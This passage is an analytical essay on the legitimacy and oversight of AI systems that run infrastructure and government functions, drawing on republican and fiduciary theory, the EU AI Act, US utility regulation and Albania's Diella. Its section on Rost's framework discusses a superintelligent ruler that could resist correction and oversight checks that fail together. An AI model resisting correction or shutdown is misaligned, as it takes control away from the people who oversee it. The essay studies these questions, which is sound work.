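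Pettit accepts some kinds of power over other people. Suppose Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only with 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can then refuse her a drink tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions and she can get the key back tomorrow. A central bank can be in Bob's position if its goals are publicly known and it answers for how it pursues them, and so could a machine. But if Bob moved abroad with the only key, Andrea could hardly exercise her right to have it back.

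Philosophers disagree about what kind of control keeps power from being arbitrary. On one view, it is enough that effective rules known to everyone reliably constrain the power. On another, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. A permanent controller with simple, published and unchangeable rules could pass the first test but not the second. Pettit requires citizens to have an equal share in controlling the state, so a town couldn't meet his standard by publishing the rules and permanently giving up its access to the controller.

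Some critics think non-domination is just a complicated name for being safe from interference. If engineers could show that a controller had only a one in a million chance of mistreating anyone, these critics might say its customers were as free as anyone could reasonably expect. Pettit replies that people with a reliably kind master still have a master. His reply is convincing when the master is a person who could change his mind, but less clearly so when it is a machine with no will of its own. A storm has no will either, and it can ruin people's lives without dominating them.

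But a controller differs from a storm if someone can change its settings, because the customers it serves may then be at the mercy of a supplier or a minister, whether or not the machine itself can dominate them. If nobody can change the settings, a critic could say that no one dominates the customers, but they would still have lost the control over their own affairs that makes non-domination worth having.

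Pettit's *Republicanism* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists ways to stop a state from becoming a master, including limited terms of office, separate powers, and decisions backed by reasons that people can challenge. He also says the system depends on active citizens who watch the government and challenge its abuses. A town could give its controller a five-year term and let an independent body change its settings, but it would still need residents who noticed unfair cuts and complained about them.

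### Authority as a trust

In *Sovereignty's Promise*, Evan Fox-Decent (2012) offers another account of how a state can have authority over people who never consented. He compares the state to a trustee, calling it a fiduciary, the general legal term for someone who holds power on others' behalf, and a "public agent of necessity". The phrase comes from cases such as that of a ship's captain who can't reach the owner of a cargo of fruit and sells it before it rots. The captain may sell without the owner's consent, but he must act in the owner's interests.

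Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016), in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*, say that it must always be possible to interpret a state's action as taken on behalf of everyone subject to its power. Those who hold the power must take account of people's interests and views, and be ready to explain how their decisions serve those people. This standard seems promising for a water controller on the night a pipe bursts, when nobody has time to ask the residents.

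Whether a machine can be loyal in this sense depends on what loyalty is. The legal scholars Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob think a fiduciary must care about the other person's interests for the right reasons. They give the example of a hedge fund whose managers let software make the investment decisions. The managers would seem disloyal even if they avoided conflicts of interest and made no improper profit. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that the law doesn't require any particular motive, so a trustee who does her job properly because she fears punishment or hopes to go to heaven has broken no rule. They also say they know of no real case like the hedge fund example.

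If Criddle and Fox-Decent are right, a machine's lack of feelings doesn't settle the matter. The rule against conflicts of interest may be a bigger obstacle, because it also applies to people who act in good faith. Suppose the company that supplies a grid controller also owns a data centre on the same grid. A fiduciary in private law would have to avoid that conflict or get the beneficiary's consent, even if the controller had never favoured the data centre. A regulator could apply the same rule to the company without proving that anything unfair had happened.

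Loyalty alone could also allow too much interference. *Sovereignty as Trusteeship and Indigenous Peoples* (2015) asks how a state that acts as a trustee can avoid becoming an "omnipotent moral busybody". This danger would be greater with a machine that knew every household's habits. People therefore need a way to end the arrangement. Rost considers this part of the fiduciary theory, which Rost says requires service in people's interests and a power to revoke, rather than their consent. John Locke also called the legislature's power "a fiduciary power to act for certain ends" and thought the people could take it back if the legislature betrayed their trust.

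Endicott (2018), in *The Public Trust*, doubts that governments are like trustees. A private trustee serves particular people, whereas a public body serves a community, and the citizens of France can't wind up France and share out the property. His criticism applies well to power cuts, because a utility can't be exclusively loyal to two parties when giving one more electricity means giving the other less. Fox-Decent can answer that a fiduciary's most basic duty is to the purpose of its power, not to any individual. But someone must then decide what that purpose requires when people's interests conflict, a choice Tucker reserves for elected politicians.

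Having duties to people also doesn't give someone a right to rule them. A passenger who seizes a ship's wheel owes the others safe steering, but this doesn't make him the captain. Necessity may give him the right to command, but only until the real captain returns.

### Rost's six dimensions

Delegation, non-domination and fiduciary duty all assume that people can judge how well their agent is doing. Rost, who directs an institute that studies the governance of advanced AI, asks what happens when they can't. He applies each of the six dimensions of his 2026 framework to an existing institution, then applies all six to a hypothetical superintelligent ruler.

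This ruler is far better than any person or institution at most of the work of governing. Its constitution limits it to a particular task, such as checking whether countries comply with treaties, and leaves everything else to ordinary governments. People can legally suspend or replace it, and must renew its mandate regularly. Rost also assumes that it at least tries to do its job.

| Dimension | What it requires | Existing institution | Result for the superintelligent ruler |
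|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible basis for authority | COMPAS risk scores in court | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Openness, answers and sanctions | Central banks | Failure that better technology might fix |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Failure that better technology might fix, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | People can contest and control its power | European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
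| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't | EU national parliaments' right to object | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Resilience | The wider system survives its failure | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it would occur however people built the ruler, as long as it was so much more capable than they were. Subsidiarity fails because people are tempted to give a successful ruler more to do. Legislatures may hand over new tasks voluntarily, a crisis may push the ruler beyond its mandate, or the limits of a task may be unclear. A town might put a successful water controller in charge of the sewers one year and flood defences the next, and each decision could be sensible on its own. Courts that enforce the limits could help. Resilience fails because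 one ruler is a single point of failure, and several rulers that check each other might be safer.

Rost thinks the two remaining structural failures are harder to fix. Legitimacy fails by the standard of public reason if nobody can follow the ruler's justifications. Non-domination fails because people can't effectively contest the decisions of something that can always outwit them. Replacing officials or rewriting the mandate wouldn't help, since the problem is the difference in ability. Rost concludes that political theorists need to work out what justification and control could mean in such a case.

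Corrigibility poses a different difficulty because a superintelligent ruler would have to accept correction even though it could resist. The Romans could appoint a dictator for up to six months in an emergency. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus defeated the threat within 16 days and immediately resigned. Rost argues this worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than other people and had to live among Romans who expected him to step down. A superintelligent ruler might accept correction because it valued human control, because engineers had made resistance impossible, or because it concluded that keeping people's trust would help it govern. Nobody has shown that any of these would work for a system that capable.

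Rost's most useful point is that the checks can fail together. Suppose a legislature, a court and an independent auditor each miss 20% of a controller's bad decisions. If they miss them independently, all three will miss only eight in every thousand (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But if the same decisions are too complicated for all of them, they could all miss the same 200 in every thousand, and three checks would be no better than one. In Rost's case, people can understand the ruler's reasons, hold it to account and contest its decisions only if they can evaluate what it does.

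### What follows for less capable systems

Rost's result depends heavily on how he describes the ruler. He calls a difference in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough for the usual checks to work, which makes it almost true by definition that the checks fail. Rost answers a related objection, that he has built democratic values into the test, by pointing out that existing institutions get varied results. This shows that the test can distinguish between institutions, but not that a very capable machine must fail it.

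A machine could be far better than people at finding a plan and still produce one they can check, like the plan for closing the town's valves. Overseers can also use AI themselves, as Rajan pointed out about central banks. Rost considers only one ruler and acknowledges that having several could change the results for resilience and non-domination. But people would still need a reason to believe that the machines weren't making the same mistakes or working together.

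He also thinks failing on any one of the six dimensions is enough to reject an arrangement, though he admits that existing institutions don't fully satisfy them all. By that standard, people might have to reject the European Commission and some central banks too. It would be fairer to ask whether a machine does worse than the institution it would replace, and whether people could reverse the change.

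Most failures of the systems that run infrastructure in 2026 look like ones that institutions can fix without a new theory of legitimacy. A dispatch program is much faster than any engineer, but engineers can read its formula, and legislators can set its priorities. A utility can save its records, limit what a learned model may change and pay to keep enough dispatchers.

Checks can fail together even without superintelligence. If a regulator, a court and an auditor all rely on logs and explanations from the company that built a controller, one false log could mislead all three. Engin and colleagues warn that a regulator can require a system to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether it is. Each overseer therefore needs some evidence that doesn't come from the company, such as readings from separate meters or inspections by its own engineers.

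Engin and colleagues also argue that some decisions belong to a "non-delegable core", for which a human must remain answerable however good the machine's output is. For a grid, these would plausibly include how to share losses, how much risk to accept and whether to keep the controller. To make sure the controller can still be removed, a regulator could have the utility switch it off for a day each month, in a different district each time, and run the grid there by hand or with the simpler backup. If the utility says this would be too dangerous in a district, the regulator will know that the override no longer works there.

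## What the law says about who decides

Few existing laws require monthly switch-off tests. Laws on automated infrastructure usually make somebody responsible for the machine, and some also require that a person be able to stop it. They seldom require anyone to check whether the service could continue once the machine is off.

### What Europe counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places heavy duties on "high-risk" AI. This category includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55* reproduces the official reason, which is that a failure could endanger lives on a large scale and seriously disrupt ordinary life.

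"Safety component" has a narrow meaning. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI intended solely for "performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation" or convenience doesn't qualify. The European Commission's draft guidelines, summarised in the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, also require the operator to be a "critical entity" designated by its government. The same program could therefore be high-risk at a large utility but not at a small one.

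The examples below come from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a guidance page for companies.

| What the AI does | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | It directly protects road users |
| Analyses traffic flow without changing any signals | No | It only provides insights |
| Measures pressure in drinking-water pipes | Yes | It is a safety component of the supply |
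| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Warns a control room that an outage is likely | No | It is one precaution among several and can't act |
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution or shutdowns | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Finds anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | It only adds to what the operator knows |

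The last two rows describe almost the same tool, so a supplier could struggle to tell which one it was selling. The Commission also leaves out a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. It accepts that bad forecasts could affect the grid's stability and lead to supply problems, but considers the link to any harm too indirect. However, a wrong forecast can help cause a shortage, as in the earlier example.

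The Act is also poorly suited to decisions about who loses power. A learning controller sold to prevent grid collapse would probably be high-risk, while one sold to share out shortages at the lowest cost might not be, even if both cut off area C. An ordinary dispatch program may not count as AI, since Commission guidelines from 2025 exclude some traditional optimisation methods. The high-risk category is designed for machines whose failure could hurt people, but a program that puts every cut on C because of a figure in a settings file is working as its designers intended.

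### A stop button and a trained supervisor

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
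- stop the system with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 26 adds duties for whoever uses the system. A utility must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

On paper, these requirements go well beyond naming somebody to blame. Whether they give people usable control depends on how regulators interpret a few words. The utility that kept only 30 of its 120 dispatchers could install a stop button and train all 30 to use it, yet pressing it would leave three-quarters of the network without an operator. A strict regulator could decide that this isn't a "safe state", or that 30 dispatchers don't have the necessary "support", while a lenient one could accept the button and the training certificates. Being aware of automation bias is also a weak protection, because people in experiments often approved things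 they should have stopped.

The EU AI Act gives people who depend on infrastructure fewer rights than people affected by other high-risk AI. As passed in 2024, it lets someone refused a loan because of a high-risk system ask for an explanation of the system's role. Article 86 withholds that right when the system falls in the critical infrastructure category. Public bodies must usually assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it, but Article 27 also exempts infrastructure systems. Utilities have an obvious reason to keep a power grid's weak points secret, but that doesn't explain why a household shouldn't learn, even in general terms, how the utility chose its street for a power cut.

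European data protection law fills a small part of this gap. It restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, and in 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The law might cover a program that shut off one named customer's water, but it probably wouldn't cover one that disconnected a whole suburb, because that program wouldn't need personal data.

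None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council moved the date to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The Parliament and Council said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were late. The change was published on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

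Older systems have longer to comply. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a controller in November 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A private utility could still buy that model in 2032. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring their existing systems into line, according to McCann FitzGerald. These rules spare companies from replacing equipment that works, but also give them a reason to put off improving it. It is unclear whether a controller's continued learning counts as a design change.

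### New York asks for a list

American regulators have started by asking utilities how they use AI. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's gas, water and electricity companies, opened the inquiry that Walton reported. Utilities must file a complete list of their uses of AI and disclose their policies, procedures and protocols for it. The commission will compare these with commonly accepted standards of AI governance.

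New York utilities must submit an inventory of their AI systems, then report twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first filings were due within 60 days, by mid-November. National Grid, one of the largest companies affected, said it would provide the inventory.

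The commission defined AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Read literally, this definition includes the dispatch program that European guidance may leave out. But the reported order doesn't limit what AI may decide, require a person to approve its decisions, or make utilities show they could operate without it.

A list is still worth having, because the commission admitted that the extent of AI in utilities' operations "remains unclear", and it can't restrict systems it doesn't know about. Its value depends on the detail in each entry, since "machine learning, outage management" wouldn't reveal that a system reconnects some districts first. In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked their own regulator for a review that would go further. Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer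 Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe* reports that the details they want from utilities include each system's objectives and level of human oversight. If a utility answered "to minimise the cost of outages", the regulator would at least know to ask what costs the system assigns to them.

A utility can also keep people formally accountable while telling the public very little about what it automates. The finance chief of Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water company, said in September that human operators would remain accountable. The company also plans to use AI agents to "execute multi-step processes autonomously", but it declined to say which processes, according to Utility Dive.

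### Certified people at the desk

Rules for grid operators were written before modern AI, on the assumption that a person is in charge. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. One requires the organisations that run the grid to staff their real-time operating positions with people NERC has certified, who must pass an exam and complete further training to stay certified. Another requires power plants and local network companies to follow the grid operator's instructions unless doing so would be unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible. Penalties for violations can exceed $1 million a day. European transmission companies must also train and certify their control room staff.

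Software can't hold a certificate, so these rules prevent a company from leaving such a desk to an AI. They don't determine how much the certified person decides. If she accepts every recommendation on her screen, the instructions still go out under her authority, and the plants must obey them. The certification rule doesn't set the number of desks either. The utility with 30 dispatchers could meet it at all six desks it still staffs.

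Another NERC standard comes closer to testing control. It requires grid operators to have a plan for losing their main control centre and to be able to switch fully to a backup within about two hours. At least once a year, they must practise the switch and run on the backup for two continuous hours. NERC wrote the standard with fires and storms in mind, and the backup centre may well run the same software as the main one. But the standard makes operators prove that their fallback works, and a regulator could extend the exercise to cover the loss of an AI controller.

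Finance has a similar rule for individual firms, separate from the trading halts that stop a whole market. Since 2018 the EU has required every firm that trades by algorithm to review its systems every year and to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all its unfilled orders, though cancelling orders is much simpler than running a city's power by hand.

### Handing public power to something that isn't an official

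Constitutions also limit who may use the state's power. In the United States, Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have been more suspicious of giving power to private parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set working conditions for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because those given the power had interests of their own.

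Private bodies may still help if an agency stays in charge. NERC is a private corporation, and its standards bind companies only after the federal energy regulator approves them. By analogy, an AI could propose a plan for power cuts and a public body could adopt it.

The Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows how little active approval this may require. Phone companies pay into a federal fund that subsidises phone and internet services. A private company estimates how much the fund needs, and its figures take effect if the Federal Communications Commission does nothing for 14 days. The lower court had objected that the commission hardly ever changed the figures. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because the company was subordinate to the commission, which could reject or revise its work.

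The company acts unless vetoed. No AI was involved, and a court might look more closely at a machine the commission couldn't understand. But if the same reasoning applied, a government could satisfy the constitution with an override it almost never used.

German law sets a stricter limit on official decisions. Since 2017, an authority may issue a decision entirely by machine only if a law allows it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. A computer may therefore calculate a vehicle tax but not decide which family most deserves a council flat. The rule separates calculating from weighing competing aims, much as Tucker's conditions do. However, it covers only formal decisions by public authorities, so it doesn't apply when a grid company opens a circuit breaker.

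Australia has treated machines' decisions in two different ways. In 2018 a federal court considered a letter, generated by a computer from an official's entries, in which the tax office appeared to settle a man's debt. The judges held by two to one that the letter wasn't a decision because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one, so the man couldn't rely on it. Australia's social security law avoids that problem by treating a program's decision as the decision of the department's most senior official.

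The second approach has the benefit of giving people someone to sue, but that official may not have known about the decision or been able to prevent it. The provision was in force throughout Robodebt, which still pursued people for years over money they didn't owe.

### When agencies automate away their expertise

In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argued that even a lawful delegation can weaken the agency that makes it. Legislatures give agencies broad powers because agencies are supposed to have expertise and to adapt quickly. An agency that relies on software it can neither explain nor correct has given up both advantages and, they argued, undermined the case for giving it those powers.

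In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. One woman with cerebral palsy had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse who assessed her had the expertise to see that her needs hadn't changed, but couldn't explain the cut and had no power to change it. During a lawsuit it emerged that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people.

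In Abiri's summary, Calo and Citron's procedural argument is that automated agencies may leave people without reasons they can understand, and courts without records they can review. Agencies can also change a policy by updating a model, when changing a written rule would have required them to invite public comment. For example, an agency that wanted to move power cuts from B to C would normally have to publish a proposal. If a supplier's update had the same effect, B and C might never be consulted.

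Good software often makes an agency more expert, and Calo and Citron don't want agencies to give up technology. They want agencies to adopt tools only when these strengthen the qualities that justify the agencies' authority. A forecast that the agency's own engineers can question would pass this test. A more accurate forecast that only the supplier understands is a harder case, because the agency gets better answers but the expertise belongs to the supplier. That accuracy gives the public a reason to trust the supplier's product, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to the agency.

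### Making legitimacy a legal test

Most rules on AI test whether it is safe or violates somebody's rights. Abiri wants regulators to make perceived legitimacy an aim of its own. He proposes three principles:

- **Integration:** an institution that the public already regards as authoritative should make the rules.
- **Familiarity:** people should receive the rules and reasons in a form they recognise.
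- **Contestation:** people should be able to get an impartial second look, with deadlines and remedies that can correct the rule as well as the individual result.

If a machine controls a town's water, an elected council could vote on the order in which streets are cut off, publish it as an ordinary rota, and let a tribunal change the rota if it was unfair. The tribunal's power to change the rota matters most for giving people control they can use. If a dialysis patient appeals and gets her water back, patients on other streets benefit only if the tribunal can also correct the rule that cut her off.

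The proposal's weakness is that a regulator who tested only for acceptance could approve an unfair arrangement, such as the rota that secretly spared the favoured streets. Abiri himself says law can't manufacture trust or replace safety. The principles would work better as requirements for institutions than as a target for approval ratings, which a utility could raise with advertising.

Mei and Broyde (2025) argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that representative institutions must lawfully delegate any public power that an algorithm uses, that communities such as tribal governments and tenant councils must be able to refuse it, and that individuals may resist systems that intrude on their conscience. They derive these demands from early modern Protestant political thought, in which public power comes from an agreement among the people and their communities.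 They also criticise treating companies' compliance with European rules as a sign that the rules are legitimate, since companies may comply only to avoid fines.

A right of refusal would give communities more control than a stop button. It suits services that one community can refuse without affecting others, such as a face-recognition lock that a tenant council doesn't want on its building, but it works poorly on a shared network. If area C refused to let the controller regulate its supply, the operator would have to balance the grid around it, and areas A and B might have to accept larger cuts. Communities on one grid could instead vote together on the controller's rules, but some of them would be outvoted.

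### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's plans for Diella, a virtual assistant, seem at first to go further than any of these laws allow. Diella was introduced on the government's website in January 2025 to help people obtain official documents. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet and said it would gradually take over decisions on public contracts and make them "100% free of corruption". The government gave no details of how people would oversee it.

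Diella had much less formal power than its title suggested. Under Albania's constitution, a minister must be eligible for parliament, which means being an adult citizen. The president's decree therefore made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, rather than appointing Diella in the usual way. Rama is legally answerable for what Diella does, and a company that loses a contract can still complain to the country's procurement review body.

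The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional and said it would go to the Constitutional Court. Under the decree's wording, the government could reply that it had appointed no machine and that Rama held the office. But that answer removes most of what was new about the idea. If Diella is only Rama's tool, his promise to remove politicians from the choice of suppliers depends on how he and the people who run Diella behave. A video presented as Diella's address to parliament on 18 September included the line that the constitution doesn't mention "flesh or blood". Parliament approved the cabinet the same day with 82 votes out of 140.

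In October Rama announced that Diella would have 83 "children", assistants that would take notes for each of his party's members of parliament, a much more limited task than awarding contracts. In December prosecutors had the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The actress who had lent her face and voice to Diella as an assistant went to court in early 2026 to stop the government from using them for a minister.

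The accusation against the agency's leaders shows why a machine that can't take bribes wouldn't be enough to prevent corruption, though the accusation doesn't concern Diella's own decisions. Someone who wants a contract could bribe the officials who write the tender's requirements, supply the data or maintain the software. Voters could blame Rama for such bribery because he is responsible for Diella, but they would need independent experts with access to the system and its records to detect it.

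### Britain's call for human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

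The compact is only a proposal so far. A parliamentary committee had requested a British AI law in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, so for now the call creates no duty for any utility. International agreement could still help where competition between countries pushes them to remove people from decisions.

Its value for infrastructure would depend on what "control" meant. Governments could all sign a promise to keep a named official responsible for every system, because most of them already have such officials. They would be less willing to promise that each operator will regularly run its service without the AI and publish the results, though that promise would be much easier to check. The independent checks in Burnham's plan could include these tests.

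Even that would leave open which humans are in control. A president who can black out a protesting city by changing one number has full control of the machine. The people in the city would need a law that barred the president from doing so, and engineers or judges able to enforce it before the blackout.
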